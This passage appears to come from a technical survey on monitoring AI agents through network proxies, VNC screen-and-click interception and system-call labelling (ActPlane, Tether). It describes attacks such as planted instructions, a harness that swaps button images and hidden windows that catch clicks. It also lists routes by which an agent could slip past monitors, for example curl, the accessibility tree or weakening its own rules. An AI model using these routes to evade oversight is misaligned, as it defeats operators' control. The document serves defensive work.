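| The program has its own list of trusted authorities, as Java and Firefox do | One program reports an untrusted certificate while others work | Install the proxy's certificate in that list too |
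| The program accepts only a particular certificate or key (pinning) | It refuses to connect even with the proxy's certificate installed | Exempt the host from decryption, or block it |
| The server requires a certificate from the client | The server rejects the proxy's connection | Give the proxy the client's certificate and private key |
| The program uses raw TCP, for example for SSH or a database | The log contains only a host and port | Permit specific hosts and refuse the rest |
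| The connection starts unencrypted and switches to TLS later, as some email connections do | The log contains a readable opening and then unreadable data | Block it, or use a service that encrypts from the start |

Some programs can also remove pinning from an application, but the application is then no longer unmodified. Browsers cause less trouble because, contrary to what many people believe, Chrome, Firefox and Safari skip the pinning check when the operator has installed the certificate authority on the machine (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017, *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*).

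It is best to install the certificate everywhere before the agent starts. A coding agent that runs into a certificate error may respond by turning off certificate checks in the project's code, and that change could outlast the session.

The newest version of HTTP runs over QUIC, which uses UDP. If the firewall redirects only TCP and lets UDP out, a page may load normally without appearing in the proxy's log. mitmproxy has fully supported QUIC since version 11, but *Mitmproxy 11* (Jain and Hils, 2024) explains that Chrome doesn't trust user-added certificate authorities over QUIC. Chrome instead falls back to an older version of HTTP, which the proxy can decrypt. An operator can usually force this fallback in all programs by blocking outgoing UDP on port 443.

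A newer difficulty is Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the host name in the first message of a connection. Under the standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026), the client gets an encryption key from the domain name system (DNS) and uses it to encrypt the real host name. An interceptor on the network can read only a public name, which many sites at one hosting company may share.

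A decrypting proxy that doesn't support this feature responds as if the client had asked for the public name. According to the IETF standard, the client then retries with different settings if it accepts the proxy's certificate for that name, and otherwise fails to connect. mitmproxy avoids the problem by removing the encryption keys from DNS replies, so the client can't encrypt the name. But this works only for lookups that pass through mitmproxy, which doesn't yet support encrypted DNS. On managed machines, the operator may be able to disable the feature instead.

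Long-lived connections need repeated checks. A WebSocket connection starts with one HTTP request and then carries messages in both directions until it closes. If the proxy checks only the first request, a script can open a harmless-looking connection and send the key an hour later. mitmproxy can decode the individual messages, so the operator can check each one.

### Whether to decrypt at all

Decryption also stops the agent's program from checking the real server's certificate itself. The program sees only the proxy's certificate and depends on the proxy to check the server's. Durumeric and colleagues found that commercial interception products often handled their connections to servers badly. They studied nearly eight billion connections to Firefox's update servers, a set of shopping sites and Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites.

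| Destination | Intercepted connections | Share of those that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 4.0% | 97% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare (US) | 10.9% | 54% |

They also tested 12 corporate proxies in early 2016. In their default settings, 11 exposed connections to known attacks, and five had severe flaws, such as failing to check certificates properly.

Those products are now about a decade old, so the results can't be used to judge a current version of mitmproxy. But the same problem can return whenever a proxy's encryption falls behind that of the programs it serves. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (October 2025) reported that most human traffic to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption, which protects against someone recording traffic today to decrypt it with a future quantum computer. If a proxy lacks this encryption,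 the traffic it forwards loses that protection, and the agent's programs can't detect the loss. The operator should keep the proxy up to date and check from inside the sandbox that the proxy rejects a test server with an expired certificate.

A decrypting proxy is also a valuable target for attackers. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026), which describes a proxy on the user's own computer, considers theft of the signing key the main risk. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate any website to that user, including sites the user never visits through the proxy. The proxy also holds every request and reply in readable form. The paper argues that this adds little danger on a personal computer, because an attacker who can break into the proxy can probably read everything else there too. That argument is much weaker for a proxy shared by many agents.

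The operator can limit the damage from a stolen signing key by installing the proxy's certificate only in the agent's sandbox. The thief could then impersonate servers to the agent's programs but not to the user's browser. According to Winninger, NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox also uses a temporary certificate authority.

Winninger avoids these risks for the agent's tool traffic by checking only host names, which he accepts is shallower than checking methods and paths. This is a good choice when the permitted sites only offer downloads, but his list includes GitHub and Hugging Face, which also accept uploads. It seems better to decrypt traffic to sites that accept uploads and check the others only by name. mitmproxy supports this because it can exempt particular hosts from decryption.

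### Adding credentials at the proxy

As in Microsoft's design, a decrypting proxy can also add passwords and access keys to requests, so the agent never has to hold them. In Docker's sandboxes, a proxy on the host puts the real key for the model provider in the request's authorisation header. A malicious script that searches the sandbox finds only a dummy key that doesn't work anywhere else.

Keeping credentials at the proxy also makes them easier to replace, though the change may not reach an agent that is already running. On Superserve, a platform for deploying agents, new sessions use the new key immediately, while active sessions use the old one until they restart. After a leak, the operator should replace the key at the proxy and also cancel the old one with its provider.

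Superserve's proxy can add credentials only to HTTP requests, so it can't help with a database login or an SSH connection. In the running example, the user may have kept the SSH key where the agent could use it to push code. If the user switches Git to HTTPS, the proxy can add an access token to each push, and the SSH key can stay outside the sandbox, where the build script can't steal it. Anthropic also describes a version that needs no decryption, in which the agent calls a tool and a server outside the sandbox logs in to the repository.

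The agent can still use a credential that it doesn't hold. If the build script sends a request to the repository, the proxy may add the token to that request too. The operator should therefore have the proxy add the token only to certain requests, such as pushes to one repository, and give the token as few permissions as possible.

### Recording and editing traffic to the model

The connection between the agent and its model can be the easiest to intercept, because some harnesses let the operator choose the model's address. In Claude Code, the operator can set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the address of a proxy. Claude Code then sends its model requests there as plain HTTP, and the proxy can read them, add the API key and forward them to Anthropic. This doesn't require a certificate, but it covers only requests to the model. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, the agent similarly sends its model requests to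 `https://inference.local`. A router outside the sandbox removes any credentials the agent supplied and adds the real ones.

This traffic contains the user's request, the tool descriptions, the model's tool calls and any reasons the model gives for them. A proxy that reads it can therefore give an outside interceptor much of the context that would otherwise have to come from the harness. The proxy also receives each tool call before the harness does, so it can change or remove the call.

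Winninger's system uses such a proxy to pass prompts and replies through a small language model, which looks for instructions planted in the content that the agent reads. Agents that log in with an API key go through LiteLLM, an existing proxy for model traffic. LiteLLM doesn't support subscription logins, such as Claude Code on a Pro plan, so a short script reads the text from those encrypted connections instead. To decrypt the traffic, the script presumably needs a certificate that Claude Code trusts. Winninger describes the current version as a proof of concept and hasn't measured how many planted instructions it catches. Planned additions include filters for data theft and personal information.

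The proxy has to repeat its edits from one request to the next. If it removes a planted instruction from a web page, the harness still has the original page and may include it in the next request. Replies often arrive in small pieces, so the proxy has to collect each tool call in full and check it before the harness can run it. The user may notice the delay.

A proxy that logs full requests can end up storing secrets. If the agent runs `cat` on an SSH key, the next request to the model will contain the key, and so will the log. The proxy can replace the key with a placeholder before forwarding or logging the request. Otherwise, the operator has to protect the log as carefully as the key itself.

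## Intercepting the screen, keyboard and mouse

When the agent in the running example clicks "Publish", a network proxy can read the request that the browser then sends. An interceptor on the desktop can act before the browser receives the click, and it can also control what the agent sees. But it has less information, because it receives only the pixels being sent to the agent and, for the click, a message that a mouse button was pressed at a certain position.

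### Where the interceptor fits

To intercept the agent's cycle of screenshots and clicks, an operator can start by giving the agent its own display. Xvfb, for example, acts as a display without a monitor and keeps its frame buffer in memory, where an interceptor can read it without involving the user's own desktop. This captures only the image, and clicks and keystrokes still arrive by whatever route the harness uses.

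A remote-desktop proxy can intercept both the screen output and the keyboard and mouse input. The desktop runs in a virtual machine or container, and the harness connects to it as if from another computer. VNC, a common remote-desktop system, uses a protocol called RFB (Remote Framebuffer) to send pixels to the harness and keyboard and mouse events to the desktop. However, some harnesses use VNC for only one of these. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, tested an agent that got its screenshots from a VNC server but clicked using pyautogui, a Python library that generates input on the desktop itself. A VNC proxy in that setup would have recorded all the screenshots but none of the clicks.

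The remaining option is to intercept at the window system. On X11, the older Linux window system, any program connected to the display can normally read other windows and generate input, so an agent with a shell can easily get around an interceptor there. On Wayland, its successor, a program can do either only through the compositor, which assembles the windows into one image and can refuse the request.

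Desktop systems also have permissions for screen recording and control, but Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that they are too coarse to let a user grant access to everything except a password manager and a bank. Alpert prefers virtual machines, or a browser that limits the agent to certain sites. If the harness supports it, a virtual machine that the harness can reach only through a VNC proxy is probably best.

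### One frame and one click through a VNC proxy

Suppose the agent's desktop measures 1920 by 1080 pixels and a firewall lets the harness reach only the proxy.

1. The harness sends a `FramebufferUpdateRequest` for the whole screen, and the proxy passes it to the real VNC server.
2. The server replies with rectangles of pixels. After the first full frame it normally sends only the parts that have changed, so the proxy has to maintain its own copy of the complete screen.
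3. The proxy saves this frame, covers any private areas on a second copy, and sends the second copy to the harness.
4. The harness sends the image to the model, which returns a left click at (412, 305).
5. The harness sends the proxy two `PointerEvent` messages of six bytes each. Both contain the coordinates. The first indicates that the left button is down, and the second that it is up again.
6. The proxy holds both messages. It looks up what was at (412, 305) in the saved frame and passes the result to whatever makes the decision.
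7. If the answer is yes, the proxy fetches a fresh frame, checks that the target hasn't changed, and forwards both messages in order. If the answer is no, it discards both.

The proxy should hold back the mouse press as well as the release. Most buttons act on the release, but a press without a release can start a drag or leave the button looking pressed.

RFB has no message for reporting a refused click, so the agent gets a screenshot showing no response and may well click again. The proxy could add a short notice to the next frame, though a model trained to distrust on-screen instructions might ignore it.

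Some VNC clients also complicate step 6 by refreshing the screen continuously, so the last frame the proxy sent may not be the one the model used. The proxy would then have to find the screenshot in the harness's traffic to the model.

### Recording every frame or one per action

An uncompressed 1920 by 1080 frame at 4 bytes per pixel takes up 8.3 MB. Ten frames a second come to 83 MB/s, or about 300 GB an hour.

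Agents act much more slowly than that. In Xu's tests, an average of 6.5 seconds passed between the screenshot and the click. Capturing one frame every 6.5 seconds produces about 1.3 MB/s, or 4.6 GB an hour, and capturing a second frame just before each click doubles this. Compression reduces all of these figures, often by a lot on a desktop with large plain areas.

This saving means the record misses anything that appears and disappears between two actions. An operator who needs a full history can store the changed rectangles from step 2 instead of whole frames. Judging a click requires the frame the agent saw when it chose the coordinates.

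### What is at (412, 305)?

The interceptor can't identify a button from a screen position alone, the way it can identify a file from its path. The same click could open a menu, place an order or do nothing, depending on what is on the screen at the time. The interceptor therefore has to find the name of the control being clicked, and there are three usual ways to do this.

| Method | Possible result for the "Publish" click | Main weakness |
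|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | The word "Publish" | Finds nothing on an icon, and can't easily tell a button from the same word in a paragraph |
| Vision model | A blue "Publish" button in a blog editor | Slower, and can misread the image |
| Accessibility tree | Role: button. Name: "Publish" | Some controls are missing, and the application supplies the names |

The accessibility tree is a structured list of controls that applications provide for screen readers and similar tools. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an interface called HCU that lets agents use this tree alongside screenshots and code. They note that custom-drawn content may have no entry in the tree, that items in a long list may be absent until they scroll into view, and that several controls can share a name. An interceptor also has to deal with malicious web pages, which can give a button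 a misleading name. It makes sense to use the tree first and compare it with the pixels. If a button is named "Save draft" in the tree but labelled "Publish" on the screen, the interceptor should hold the click.

The interceptor should also take the pixels directly from the display, because a compromised harness can easily falsify its copy. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) described a compromised harness that used eight lines of Python to swap the images of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials", before the model received the screenshot. A click on the apparent "Acknowledge Alert" button would then open the dialog for resetting credentials.

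The defence runs outside the agent and checks each click. It cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. It separately compares the model's stated reason for the click with stored examples of acceptable and dangerous reasons. A check takes about 14 milliseconds, although that figure is for a data-centre GPU.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 260 screenshots from professional software, each with one correct click and three simulated misclicks. The best version caught 87.4% of the misclicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks. It therefore blocked about one correct click in nine, which would mean five or six false alarms in a task with 50 clicks. That is too many for blocking clicks automatically, but the method might be accurate enough for choosing which clicks to check further.

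### The "Publish" click

A "Publish" button is hard to check by appearance because it looks the same whether or not the user wants the result. Liu and colleagues tried 20 scenarios, half of them dangerous, with neutral buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm". The image check missed all 10 dangerous scenarios, while the check on the model's reasons caught them all.

However, the dangerous reasons in this test were explicit, such as "sending stolen API keys". An agent that has followed a planted instruction would more likely give an innocent reason, and a hijacked harness could supply any reason. So the perfect score is weak evidence that the check would work in an attack.

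In the running example, the user asked the agent to fix a failing test. When the click arrives, the interceptor can determine that it is on a button named "Publish" and read the browser window's title and address. It can also read the text in the editor, the name of the logged-in account and any setting that makes the post public. It should store all of this and the picture with the held click, because whoever has to approve the click needs to know what the agent is about to publish and where.

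The agent can also publish without clicking. It might press Tab until the button has keyboard focus and then press Enter, or use a shortcut such as Ctrl+Enter. These keystrokes have no coordinates, so the interceptor has to look up the focused control in the accessibility tree. If the interceptor checks only mouse clicks, the agent may bypass it by accident.

Typed text needs a separate check from the one Liu and colleagues use for clicks. A VNC proxy receives a press and a release for each key. It could forward ordinary letters and hold Enter until it has checked the whole text, but some applications save or search after every letter. For those, the proxy would have to collect and check the text before forwarding any of it.

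### Answering permission dialogs in a terminal

A terminal is much easier to read than a graphical screen because its output arrives as text and needs no character recognition. A full screen is typically 80 columns by 24 rows, or 1,920 characters.

In Zhong and colleagues' 112 file tasks, a test program answered permission requests by running each unmodified agent in a pseudo-terminal, a software terminal that another program can read and type into. The test program typed in the task and watched the virtual screen. When a permission dialog appeared, it sent the keystrokes for a fixed answer, then waited up to three minutes for the agent to be ready for more input. It also saved pictures of the dialogs so that the researchers could inspect unusual runs.

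The harnesses differ in their layouts, dialogs and keys, and in how they show that they are busy, so the researchers wrote an adapter for each one. An update that rewords a harness's dialog could break that harness's adapter.

This driver takes the user's place at the keyboard, whereas a VNC proxy sits between the agent and a desktop. An operator could turn the driver into a safeguard by replacing its fixed answer with a decision made for each dialog. But the driver would still act only when the harness displays a dialog, so it couldn't stop anything the harness runs without one. A file that the agent prints could also contain text that imitates a dialog, so the adapter would have to check where the dialog appears on the screen and whether the harness is waiting for an answer.

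### The screen changes before the click lands

A page may finish loading and move its buttons between the screenshot and the click, or a dialog may open on top of them. This is a check-to-use race like the one on system calls, but with a much longer gap. Xu measured gaps of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6.

In one of Xu's attacks, a program keeps a window hidden and raises it over a "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot. Claude's click landed on the attacker's window in all 45 trials. Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before the click and makes three comparisons:

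- It compares a patch of 160 by 160 pixels around the target with the same patch in the original screenshot.
- It compares the rest of the screen, and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed.
- It looks for new windows with suspicious titles.

With Claude, comparing screenshots stopped all 180 attacks that changed something visible, and it took less than 0.1 seconds per click. It almost entirely failed against an attack that places a transparent layer over a web page to catch the click, because the layer changes no pixels.

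Xu found no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but that is too few to rule out a rate of nearly 10%. The limit of 0.2% also looks too strict for a busy desktop. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is about 4,150 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide, so a small video or an animated advertisement could cancel every click. The attacks assume that the attacker already runs a program in the agent's desktop session, and on X11 such a program could generate the clicks itself, so the check may be more useful against ordinary accidents.

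HCU, from Wang and colleagues, instead compares the windows' positions, which one is in front and which one is active. If any of these has changed, HCU blocks the click and returns a new screenshot so the model can choose again. An animated advertisement doesn't trigger this check, but the check also misses a page that rearranges itself inside its window. For browsers, *Secure-CUA* (2026) compares the page's address and the type and position of its elements as well as the image, which could reveal some changes that a screenshot doesn't show.

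Waiting for a person to approve an action makes the gap longer. If the user takes two minutes to approve the "Publish" click, the page may have changed completely, so the final comparison has to come after the approval.

Coordinates can also be wrong on a screen that hasn't changed. Many harnesses shrink screenshots before sending them to the model. If a harness reduces 1920 by 1080 to 1280 by 720, a click the model places at (412, 305) belongs at about (618, 458) on the real screen. A VNC proxy receives the converted coordinates. An interceptor that reads the model's traffic receives the original ones, and if it doesn't convert them, it will examine a point about 256 pixels away from the target. High-resolution displays can introduce another scaling factor, because some programs use physical pixels and others use larger logical ones.

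Models also click in different places when aiming at the same button. In Xu's tests, GPT-4o clicked about 50 pixels lower than Claude. An interceptor should therefore find the control that contains the clicked point rather than assume the target is in the middle of a small crop.

### Hiding parts of the screen

Masking has to happen before the screenshot leaves the operator's machine, which rules out asking a remote model what to hide. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) decides locally whether to allow each screen, mask part of it or ask the user.

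The same item can be private in one task and necessary in another. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this on phones. A local model first works out what the user's task requires. CAPED then chooses what to hide by default based on which app is open, such as photos in a gallery, or both text and images in a messaging app. It locates the text and images on the screen, reveals those that match the task and covers the rest. If the task is to send a beach photo to Bob, CAPED should leave that photo visible and cover other photos and contacts. It also replaces Bob's name with the same placeholder in the task and on the screen, so the remote model can find the right contact without learning the name.

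Researchers planted private facts in 28 tasks and had a language model look for them in the screenshots. Among completed tasks, masking reduced the share of irrelevant private facts that leaked from 77% to 27%, with sensitive facts given more weight. Replacing only private text reduced it to just 75%. On 116 ordinary tasks without planted secrets, masking lowered the agent's success rate from 66.4% to 55.2%. It also added about 2.3 seconds to a step that otherwise took about 8 seconds.

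CAPED can also hold a click on a masked area and ask the user whether to reveal it. This would be a good remedy for excessive masking, but there is very little evidence for it. The feature was used only a few times, a program approved the requests automatically, and Shen and colleagues found no case where it clearly helped.

Private items appear to be harder for models to find on desktop screens than on phone screens. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 4,080 screenshots. On average, the models found 52.9% of the private items on Android but only 13.5% on PCs. An item counted as found only if the model got both its text and its position right. This is strict but appropriate, since a mask in the wrong position doesn't hide the item.

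Even accurate masks make it harder for a model to find the right button. In the same study, people marked the private areas of 970 Android screens by hand. Masking those areas lowered the accuracy of three general-purpose models at locating the right button from around 97% to between 71% and 79%. Black boxes hid 93% to 98% of the private items, depending on which model tried to recover them, while invented replacement text hid only 81% to 87%. Most of these tests used recorded screenshots, so they don't show how often a live agent would recover from a wrong click.

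When the operator knows in advance what is private, hiding a whole window is more reliable than searching the screen for sensitive details. A compositor tracks where each window is, so it can leave a password manager's window out of the image the agent receives. A browser tab is harder to hide because it shares a window with other tabs. The operator can also keep the password manager off the agent's desktop, which is simpler than hiding it.

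If the interceptor only hides a field's pixels, an agent could still click on the field, copy its contents and paste them somewhere visible. The interceptor should therefore also block input to anything it has hidden and check the clipboard, which VNC can transmit as text.

### Trying the click on a copy

An operator could let the agent click in a copy of the desktop and inspect the result before anything happens to the original. In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) built a system that copies a running desktop, including its open windows and the memory of its programs.

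TClone briefly pauses the desktop and recreates its processes in a new container. As in DeltaBox, the copy and the original share unchanged memory, but frame buffers change constantly, so each copy gets its own. The compositor also runs inside the container, so each copy has its own windows, pointer and clipboard.

TClone created 16 copies in about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds for CRIU, a standard Linux tool for saving and restoring processes. Agents using TClone's copies finished their tasks up to 1.5 times faster than with CRIU and up to 1.9 times faster than with full virtual machines. Huang and colleagues measured speed and memory use but did not test whether the copies help catch harmful clicks. TClone also requires a modified Linux kernel.

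Trying an action in a copy works well when the effects stay on the machine, as with "Delete" in a file manager or "Apply" in a settings window. It helps much less with "Publish". TClone closes outside connections when it makes a copy, but the copied browser still has the user's login and can connect again. If it reaches the website, the click in the copy publishes the actual post; otherwise, the copy shows an error instead of what the click would have done. Huang and colleagues say that TClone can't undo emails or payments, and they propose restricting network access or requiring explicit approval for such actions.

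### Actions that never appear on the screen

A screen interceptor covers less and less of what agents do, because many no longer work only through the mouse and keyboard. HCU also lets an agent operate controls directly through the accessibility tree. Wang and colleagues counted the desktop calls that agents made through HCU and found that GPT-5.4 used the tree for 80% of them, Grok 4.7 for 68% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 51%. Claude Opus 5.5 instead used screenshots, mouse and keyboard for 94%. A VNC proxy would miss every action an agent takes through the tree and every shell command, including those that use a tool such as `xdotool` to generate clicks inside the desktop.

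An operator can block the accessibility route by giving the agent only a VNC connection to the desktop. The drawbacks may be acceptable. When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-5.4's access to the accessibility tree but left it screenshots and code, its score on a desktop benchmark fell from 65.6% to 62.8%, and the cost per task rose by 12%.

Screen checks still miss changes made without any window. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a check that runs before clicks, typing and other actions that change the computer's state. But if a program sends an email through a mail service's programming interface, there is nothing on the screen to check, and such actions need a separate safeguard, according to the paper. In the running example, the agent could publish the same post with one `curl` command. The desktop would look the same, and only the network proxy could stop it.

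## Working out what the observed events amount to

In the running example, a file interceptor records that a process opened `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, and a proxy records a POST request to `collector.example`. These events look like theft, but neither record proves it. `git push` opens the same key when it logs in over SSH, and many harmless programs send POST requests. The operator has to work out whether the two events are connected, whether the request could have contained the key, and whether the task called for these actions. The distance between a low-level event and its meaning for the task is called the semantic gap.

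### One call can mean many things

A single system call reveals little, and *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a complex command can make thousands of calls. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs use the same `write` call to save a file, send data over the network or pass data to another process. A monitor can tell these apart only if it has tracked what the program opened earlier.

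Even a precise description of an action may not show whether it is harmful. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change to `/etc/crontab`, Linux's list of scheduled jobs. The change is fine if the user asked for a nightly backup, but not if the agent got the idea from a malicious web page.

Harm can also come from a combination of harmless steps. Adam and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and then publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, so the two steps together leak it. They found that Claude 4.5 Haiku could make this mistake.

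The simplest way to interpret system calls is to write a rule for each suspicious one. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that claims to refresh a cache but uploads the user's SSH keys. The harness logs one successful tool call, while the system calls show `curl` opening the private key and then connecting to an outside server. AgentSpy raises an alert for each of these two system calls, and its rules caught four of five categories of attack with no false alarms in 50 runs. But as described, the rule about private keys would also raise an alert for an ordinary `git push` over SSH. And if a program first copied the key to `/tmp/notes`, a later upload of that file would trigger only the rule about unfamiliar servers, or neither rule if the upload went to GitHub.

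### Linking an event to its cause

A monitor has to establish that two records have a common cause before it combines them. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) warn that matching records by time is risky when several agents or tools run at once, because the nearest event may belong to a different one and the monitor could attribute it to the wrong agent. ExecWeave links a tool call to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. In their tests, it correctly made no link when several processes fitted, but it made a wrong link when the right process was missing from the record.

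AgentSight uses three clues to link an event to a model's response: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether the response mentions the same file or address. This works for immediate effects, but the first two clues can fail for a scheduled job, because it may run an hour later and the system's scheduler starts it, not the agent.

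To trace events back to their source, Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe assigns a number to the exchange that begins when the agent sends the model a new prompt. It attaches that number to any file the agent then writes and to any process that opens the file. In one test, the system's scheduler ran a malicious script that an agent had written earlier, and AgentLoupe traced the resulting network connection back to the original exchange. AgentLoupe increased the running time of three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often it links unrelated events or misses real links.

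### What 64 projects ask of their agents

A monitor also needs to know what the user or project permits. Many projects write this down in instruction files for agents, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied these files in 64 popular GitHub repositories and extracted 2,116 statements. They counted a statement as a policy if it requires, forbids or sets a condition on something the agent does, which left 1,361 policies. They then classified each policy by what a program would need in order to check it:

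| What a check needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the model's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` |
| A single event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events, linked by order or data flow | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

Zheng and colleagues call the policies in the last three rows, 83% of the total, system-observable. Interception is less useful than this figure implies. An ordinary code checker is better for most rules about the contents of files, and ActPlane, the system the paper introduces, enforces only the last two rows, or 45% of policies. Rules about order or data flow are a minority, but 81% of the repositories have at least one.

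Only 26.4% of the system-observable policies name every command and path that a check would need. Another 64.2% refer to something specific to the project, such as "the test suite", and 9.4% depend on the current task, such as a rule against updating dependencies without approval. Among policies about order or data flow, 95% need project or task context. An operator therefore can't write one fixed set of rules and use it for every project.

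AI agents did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. The researchers favoured recent projects about AI agents, so the shares may differ for other kinds of projects.

### Rules that an agent writes and the kernel enforces

ActPlane divides the work between the agent and the kernel. An agent that has read the repository knows what "the test suite" refers to, so it translates the instruction into a precise rule. The kernel then enforces the rule on every process the agent starts. For a Rust project like the one in the running example, "run tests before committing" could become:

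`kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT unless after exec "cargo" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.rs"`

This rule stops `git commit` unless `cargo test` has succeeded since the last change to a Rust file. ActPlane attaches the label `AGENT` to the agent's process, and every child process inherits it, so the rule also covers a commit made inside a script. FORGE's text match, described earlier, would miss that commit.

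Labels also track data. For example, a rule can attach a label to a secrets file such as `.env`. Any process that reads the file acquires the label, and another rule can stop labelled processes from connecting to outside servers. This technique is called information-flow control. ActPlane can `block` an operation before it happens, `kill` the process afterwards, or `notify` the agent. Each rule includes a reason, so the agent learns what to do and doesn't just receive an error code.

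A hijacked agent could write useless rules for itself, so the operator should load any rule that matters for security before the agent starts. The agent can add to these rules, but the kernel rejects any change that would weaken them.

Rules that name commands are still fairly easy to satisfy or avoid. A rule that names `git` wouldn't match a different Git program, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Judging by the published grammar, the agent could also satisfy the rule above by running only one package's tests.

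To test ActPlane, the researchers took 38 rules from the study and generated five short coding sessions for each, three that broke the rule and two that followed it. The agent could continue for a few steps after any warning.

| System | Sessions with the right outcome |
|---|---|
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% |
| A language model that checks each tool call | 48.4% |
| Information-flow control on tool calls | 48.9% |
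| ActPlane with bare error codes | 53.7% |
| ActPlane with reasons | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while the three tool-call systems detected 34% to 40%. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts and other indirect routes. Giving the agent a reason was as important as detecting the violation. The agent complied after 97.7% of detections when it received a reason, but after only 31.4% when it received an error without one.

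ActPlane interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions that followed the rules, usually because the agent-written rule was too broad. These sessions were designed to come close to a violation, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of typical agent work and 6.5% to that of a Linux kernel build.

Agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106 of a separate set of 361 workplace tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, using rules that a model wrote from the task description alone. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

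### How Tether turns system calls into actions

Tether, which Google DeepMind researchers and others published in November 2026, also uses labels. But it runs each shell command on a temporary copy of the files and checks the effects before they become permanent, so it doesn't have to decide on every file change immediately.

1. Tether puts a disposable copy-on-write layer (OverlayFS) over the real directories and runs the command there.
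2. The Linux tool `strace` records the system calls of the command and its child processes. Tether uses them to work out which files each process has read, including data that reached it through a pipe from another program.
3. If a process sends a web request, a local proxy holds it. The system calls identify the process and the numeric address. The proxy's record adds the host name and, if the proxy can read the request, the URL and body. Tether joins the two records and checks both the address and the name, so a program can't hide a forbidden address behind a false name.
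4. From the combined record, Tether infers a list of abstract actions, such as `copy` and `uploadNet`.
5. A monitor compares each action with the policy. If it allows the action, it updates the labels.
6. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the file changes to the real disk. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy can't hold requests until the command finishes, because the command may need a reply to continue. It releases each request once the policy allows everything up to that point. If a later action breaks the policy, Tether can discard the files but can't recall requests already sent.

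The inference in step 4 depends mainly on what a process has already read:

| Observed behaviour | Inferred action |
|---|---|
| Writes to a file, having read no other file | `write` |
| Writes to a file, having read one other file | `copy` |
| Writes to a file, having read several | `concatenate` |
| Prints output, having read a file | `read`, because the output goes to the agent |
| Sends data to a server, having read files | `uploadNet`, once for each file |
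| Sends data to a server, having read no files | `sendNet` |

Tether ignores the standard system files that almost every program reads when it starts. Otherwise nearly every command would appear to copy or upload them.

### How the labels change

In Tether's example policy, confidentiality has four levels: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. A second label records whether data is Trusted or Untrusted. The monitor stores a label σ(r) for each file or server r, and a label T for the agent's context, which covers everything the agent has read so far. The symbol ⊔ means the stricter of two labels, so Public ⊔ Sensitive is Sensitive. A prime marks a label's value after the action.

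| Action | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| `read(r)` | T′ = T ⊔ σ(r) | The agent's context becomes at least as sensitive as the file |
| `write(r)` | σ′(r) = σ(r) ⊔ T | The file becomes at least as sensitive as the agent's context |
| `copy(s, d)` | σ′(d) = σ(s) ⊔ loc(d) | The new file d takes the label of the source s, or of the location it is saved in if that is stricter |
| `uploadNet(s, h)` | No change | The policy checks the labels before the data goes to host h |

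Distinguishing `read` from `copy` avoids many unnecessary refusals. If an agent runs `cat` on a sensitive file, the contents enter its context, and anything it writes later might reveal them. If it runs `cp`, the command copies the data to another file without the agent receiving it, so only the new file becomes sensitive.

The trust label helps protect against planted instructions. If the operator labels outside websites Untrusted, an agent that reads a page from one of them also becomes Untrusted. The policy can then block the agent's requests for administrator rights, whatever instructions the page contained.

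### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the rules with a company inventory, `data/servers.csv`, which the user has labelled Sensitive. The agent may work with it locally and may also upload a public status report to GitHub. The policy allows uploads only of Public files. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Inferred action | Decision | Label of the report afterwards |
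|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` with `curl` | `uploadNet(scratch/report.txt, api.github.com)` | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report with `cp` | `copy(data/servers.csv, scratch/report.txt)` | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Repeat command 1 exactly | `uploadNet(scratch/report.txt, api.github.com)` | Refuse | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so no check that considers one command at a time could tell them apart. The label on the report distinguishes them.

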